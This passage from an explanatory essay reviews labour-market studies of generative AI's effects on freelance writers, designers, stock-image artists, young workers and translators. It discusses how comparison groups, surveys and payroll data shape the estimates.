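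Researchers need to estimate how much work people would have had without AI. Nobody can observe that, so they look for a comparison group. Suppose clients on a freelance website post 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 700 afterwards, while posts for a kind of work that AI hardly affects fall from 1,000 to 900. Writing posts would presumably have fallen to 900 as well, so AI accounts for a shortfall of 200 posts, or 22 per cent. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that posts for the two kinds of work would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier months, but they can't prove the assumption.

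The method doesn't require a settled definition of augmentation or knowledge of how any individual client divided up the work. It doesn't identify the people who lost the 200 jobs, but a union preparing for negotiations or an illustrator deciding whether to retrain can still use the estimate.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

AI's effects on freelancers are the easiest to detect. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that ordinary employment contracts adjust slowly and most jobs combine many tasks, so a firm can use a lot of AI before its payroll changes. But a freelancer's client can just stop posting jobs.

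Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, analysed 1.2 million job posts from a large, unnamed platform. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million posts into 116 skill groups. All three datasets end in 2023, so the results don't cover later changes.

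| Study | What it measured | Comparison group | Main results for creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Each freelancer's monthly jobs and earnings | Freelancers in occupations AI affected less | Writing: 2% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings. Design and art: 2.1% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Data entry, video and audio services | Writing down 30%, graphic design down 18%, 3D modelling down 16% |
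| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | 45 groups of skills that language models hardly affect | Skills that ChatGPT can replace down 25%, including "About Us" web pages down 59% |

The results for writing range from 2 per cent to 30 per cent partly because the studies measured different things. Demirci and colleagues counted job posts, which show what clients ask for, but as few as a quarter of the posts on the platform they studied led to a hire. Hui and colleagues collected profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their data exclude writers who had already closed their accounts. When some writers leave, those who stay can share the remaining jobs. For example, if jobs fall from 100 to 70 and the number of writers falls from 50 to 36, each remaining writer gets only about 3 per cent fewer jobs.

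The average freelancer in the Upwork data earned about $200 a month there, so a 5.2 per cent fall is roughly $10. For many of them Upwork was probably a sideline. But a strong record didn't protect people who relied on it more, since top freelancers did no better than others. Some results suggest they did worse, possibly because they charged more and didn't cut their prices much after a cheap substitute appeared.

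The 25 per cent fall that Teutloff and colleagues found is relative to demand for other skills. Posts for skills that ChatGPT could replace fell by only 7 per cent, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in demand for other skills. Writers and translators would presumably have shared in that growth without ChatGPT, so missing it is a real loss, though a writer might not notice it.

Comparison groups can go out of date too. In 2023, researchers could reasonably treat video and audio services as work that AI hardly affected. A researcher who did the same now would underestimate the losses in writing and design, because AI can also take work from video editors and voice actors.

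Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in the exposed categories were more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise just because small jobs have disappeared, even if freelancers earn less in total. Suppose clients used to post four jobs at $50 and one at $500, for an average of $140. If AI replaces the four small jobs, the average rises to $500 while freelancers' total income falls from $700 to $500. Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in demand was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks, the shortest in their data, which fits this explanation.

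Early findings also differed on image-based work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell in the kinds of freelance work most exposed to language models. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper about Kenyan freelancers, the 2023 study found no such effect for image-based work. But the 2023 study examined the effects of ChatGPT, which couldn't make images at the time. Image generators had come out several months earlier, and the two studies that used those release dates found losses in design.

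### What clients asked for in 2026

The newest data on freelancers come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancing can thrive together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork posts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026.

| Type of work | Share of posts, 2025 | Share of posts, 2026 | Relative change |
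|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | Down 31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | Down 11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | Down 1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | Up 16% |

Writing's share is still falling more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, so the early drop wasn't just clients experimenting briefly and then coming back. Graphic design has nearly kept its share since 2025, but this comparison doesn't show whether designers recovered the work they lost in 2022 and 2023.

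Shares also don't show whether clients posted more jobs or fewer. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts on Upwork overall, so the total was falling too. Video and animation's share of posts grew by about a third. If the total had fallen by a quarter, there would have been about as many video and animation posts as before.

Chin and colleagues also compared Upwork with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations and video and animation only 1 per cent. Of 63 types of work, 43 fitted the pattern we would expect if people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring, with types that were relatively common in ChatGPT losing share on Upwork and relatively rare ones gaining it. The ChatGPT sample is a poor guide to video because it doesn't capture clients' use of separate video generators.

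Some clients now pay for work that involves AI. The researchers counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these projects were about 52 per cent higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects were mostly bigger.

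Clients now pay separately for correcting AI output, which is some evidence for the workplace researchers' argument. It doesn't show whether the writers who lost commissions got these projects. AI-related job posts often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before, such as generating video with AI and then adding motion graphics, and a writer of blog posts may have none of the skills required.

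Some freelancers use AI even though they expect it to replace them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen thought it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and thirteen were in both groups. An individual freelancer can't easily refuse a tool that makes everyone else so much faster. Mostafizur Rahman, who designs graphics and edits video, said AI could take at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs because of AI.

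### A picture market that let AI in

Stock images are ready-made pictures that companies license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 one of the largest stock-image platforms began to accept AI-generated pictures if the artists labelled them. The platform excluded AI-generated pictures from some markets, including pictures that contained brand names, because of legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used those markets as the comparison group in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*.

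Goldberg gave newer estimates in a talk for the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The change increased the number of images that artists produced by 136 per cent, the number of active artists by 47 per cent and total sales by 82 per cent. But the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29 per cent, and sales of their pictures fell by 28 per cent.

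The market boomed for buyers and the platform, and both total sales and the number of artists grew. But those totals don't show that the artists who worked without AI lost customers to newcomers. These artists couldn't respond by cutting prices because the platform charges the same for every picture.

The two falls are almost equal, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. An income survey of those who stayed could therefore show little change even after more than a quarter of the group had left.

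Some of those artists may not have lost their living. Some may have started selling AI pictures themselves, and others may have moved to markets where the platform still banned AI, which would make the gap between the two kinds of market larger than the actual loss. The estimated increase in active artists also fell from 88 per cent in the 2025 version to 47 per cent in the 2026 version, so the exact figures may change again.

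The platform's rules also made a difference. It requires legal permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is harder to get for a generated face. Goldberg and Lam found that artists working without AI kept more of the market for pictures of people than for other subjects. In some small, specialised markets, however, almost all production shifted to AI.

Two studies of art-sharing sites found that artists also publish less when AI pictures appear. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrators on the site Pixiv cut their uploads most if they drew characters, such as Pokémon, that AI users were also generating in large numbers. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21 per cent fewer works after the site introduced an image generator, compared with artists who made crafts. DeviantArt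 had also begun to include members' work in training data by default, so some artists may have held back pictures to keep them from being used this way. Neither result measures lost income, since people post much of this work for free.

### Artists on the payroll and in the census

The evidence on artists' earnings in general is much less alarming. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025; published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026), Makridis compared US artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models, using data from 2017 to 2024. He found little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, but this result depended on how he set up the comparison.

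Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, reports exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers and about 0.54 for special-effects artists and animators. Art directors, producers and directors, and disc jockeys are all around 0.50. Craft artists and choreographers score a little under 0.3, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

The scores are a weak point because they cover only language models and so leave out voice cloning, for example. Voice actors would normally count as actors, who have one of the lowest scores, so losses like those of the displaced store voices would appear in the group that AI supposedly hardly affects. That would make the exposed occupations look better by comparison. The method would also miss a fall in pay across all the arts, because it detects only differences between artists.

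Makridis used two sources of pay data. One covers only payroll jobs, while the other, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, includes freelancers. In the household survey, earnings in exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, then lost some of that gain in 2024. Working hours rose more clearly and stayed high. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* suggests that people may be producing more versions and doing more coordination without earning more for it. If so, their hourly pay has fallen even if their annual earnings have not.

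These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay before 2025. They don't cover the two years since, in which image and video generators have improved a great deal.

### Young workers who don't get hired

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records up to June 2026 from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11 per cent in occupations more exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones.

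Employment in the exposed group is now at 89 per cent of its 2022 level, which is 19 per cent lower than the 110 per cent it would have reached if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the one among young people came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

The 19 per cent figure covers all exposed occupations, including software development and customer service, so it isn't an estimate for young designers or copywriters. The main analysis also leaves out part-timers and includes very few firms with fewer than ten staff, so it misses many small studios. It still adds to the debate about creative work by pointing to lost opportunities that nobody inside a workplace would experience, since everyone Clarke and Joffe might interview at an agency that stops recruiting juniors still has a job.

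The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate. That seems to support the distinction between automating and augmenting. But the researchers took their labels from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, and that classification doesn't show who does the rest of the work. The labels may still help predict which occupations will hire fewer beginners.

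Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

A separate study by Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among people in the most exposed occupations. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations had dropped by about 14 per cent compared with 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who can't get a first job in design may take a different job or go back to university, and wouldn't count as an unemployed designer. A freelance illustrator with half as many commissions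 as before wouldn't count as unemployed either.

### New tasks in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI use to Danish records of pay and working hours. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's launch, and their estimates rule out average changes of more than 2 per cent. Another version of the research, *Large language models, small labor market effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

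The surveys covered eleven exposed occupations. Journalism and marketing were the closest to creative work, and the surveys did not include illustrators or designers.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that pay and hours stayed the same while employers reorganised tasks and created new ones, including generating content with AI, overseeing it and integrating it into other work. People who adopted AI also moved into better-paid occupations where it was more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings. The study supports workplace researchers more than any other large dataset on jobs does, because it found changes that data on pay and hours alone would not show.

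Yet a workplace's own hours can't show the commissions that outside photographers or writers have lost.

### What association surveys can add

Professional associations survey people who are missing from payroll data. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, the UK's trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. In the later Association of Illustrators survey, almost half of illustrators said they had.

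The two surveys don't prove that the share nearly doubled, because different people answered them. Members choose whether to respond, and someone who has just lost a client to an image generator has more reason to respond. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an illustrator who gave up and found other work has probably stopped paying the membership fee and won't receive the next survey.

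A question about whether someone has lost work also doesn't distinguish one cancelled book cover from the end of a career. Respondents may not know why a client stopped hiring them, as the voice actors' survey found. Associations could get better evidence by asking the same members each year about their income and number of commissions, and by following up with those who leave.

### When translators correct machines

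Translators faced this situation before most other creative workers, because machine translation was in wide use years before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because tools such as Google Translate had already affected demand. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for translation between Western European languages still fell by 23 per cent after ChatGPT, compared with unaffected skills. Their data begin in 2021, so the figure excludes work that translators lost before then.

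Much of the remaining work is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, often for a lower rate per word. Suppose a translator earns £250 a day by translating 2,500 words at 10p each. If an agency pays 5p a word for post-editing, the translator would have to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same.

A client with 500,000 words to translate each year would once have paid £50,000 for 200 days of work. It would now pay £25,000 for 100 days. Translators would lose half their paid days unless clients ordered twice as many words. A survey of daily earnings would show no change among those who still had work, and they would all still be called translators.

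This is augmentation for the translators who still have work, and replacement for whoever used to work the other 100 days.

The remaining translators' earnings depend on how much correction each draft needs. If a draft is so bad that a translator gets through only 4,000 words in a day, the day's pay falls to £200. The agency usually sets the rate before anyone knows how much correction a text will need. A product manual may need very little. An advertising slogan that relies on a pun may need a completely new version, which the translator then has to write at the rate for correcting a draft. In a legal contract, the translator may have to check every sentence against the original to find a single "not" that the machine dropped.

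Records of how long translators spend post-editing different kinds of text could show which discounts on their pay are fair. But better machine translation would make larger discounts fair, and agencies could use the same records to justify them.

Competition can push rates down further. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that found that writing and translation jobs declined faster than the number of active freelancers after ChatGPT's release. The remaining translators then have more rivals for each job and less power to refuse a rate of 5p a word. In the Society of Authors survey, 43 per cent of translators said that generative AI had reduced the value of their income, compared with 36 per cent who said they had lost work.

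Machine translation also covers a huge amount of text that nobody would have paid a person to translate, such as hotel reviews and online comments. Counting this text as lost work would greatly exaggerate translators' losses.

### Why the results differ

Studies of freelance platforms find losses within months because clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, while studies of payrolls find changes mainly in hiring. The difference reflects timing as well as employees' greater protection, so similar losses may still appear in payroll data later.

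Experience seems to protect employees much more than freelancers. In the US payroll data, older workers in exposed occupations kept pace with their peers, while the top freelancers on Upwork lost at least as much as the rest. One plausible explanation is that employees' jobs are more often what Garicano, Li and Wu call strong bundles, whose tasks are hard to separate, whereas even a top-rated freelance writer usually sells a separate piece of text.

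The type of task also explains part of the difference in results. Demand has fallen most for short, standard pieces of writing and has held up better so far for video. Few of the results for employees separate creative tasks, so an average for marketing departments could hide a fall in copywriting and a rise in video production.

Makridis's figures stop in 2024, and the Danish results are from roughly the same time. AI agents have since become much better at completing whole freelance projects, so a finding of no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about 2027, even if it was correct.

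The disagreement about young employees is harder to explain. The US gap had reached 15 per cent by mid-2025, not long after the period in which the Danish study found no effect on early-career jobs. The two countries have different labour markets, and the Danish study compared people's pay and hours while the American one counted how many young people had jobs. Something other than AI may also have caused much of the American gap.

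### Work that leaves no trace

None of these datasets shows how people rearranged the work that remained. When posts for graphic design fall by 18 per cent, clients may be using images from a generator without checking them, or a marketing assistant may be spending every Friday fixing them. The freelancer loses the same amount in both cases, but the client saves much less in the second and might start hiring designers again after accounting for the assistant's time.

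Workplace studies can include the marketing assistant but usually miss the designer and people who have left the trade. A researcher could trace some of them through old invoices and staff lists, then ask what they do now.

Lost work is even harder to detect when nobody ever commissioned it. A café that opens in 2026 may generate its logo, menu and posters with AI. Because it has never hired a designer, its decision doesn't show up as a drop in invoices or job posts, and the designer who would have got the work ten years earlier doesn't know the café exists.
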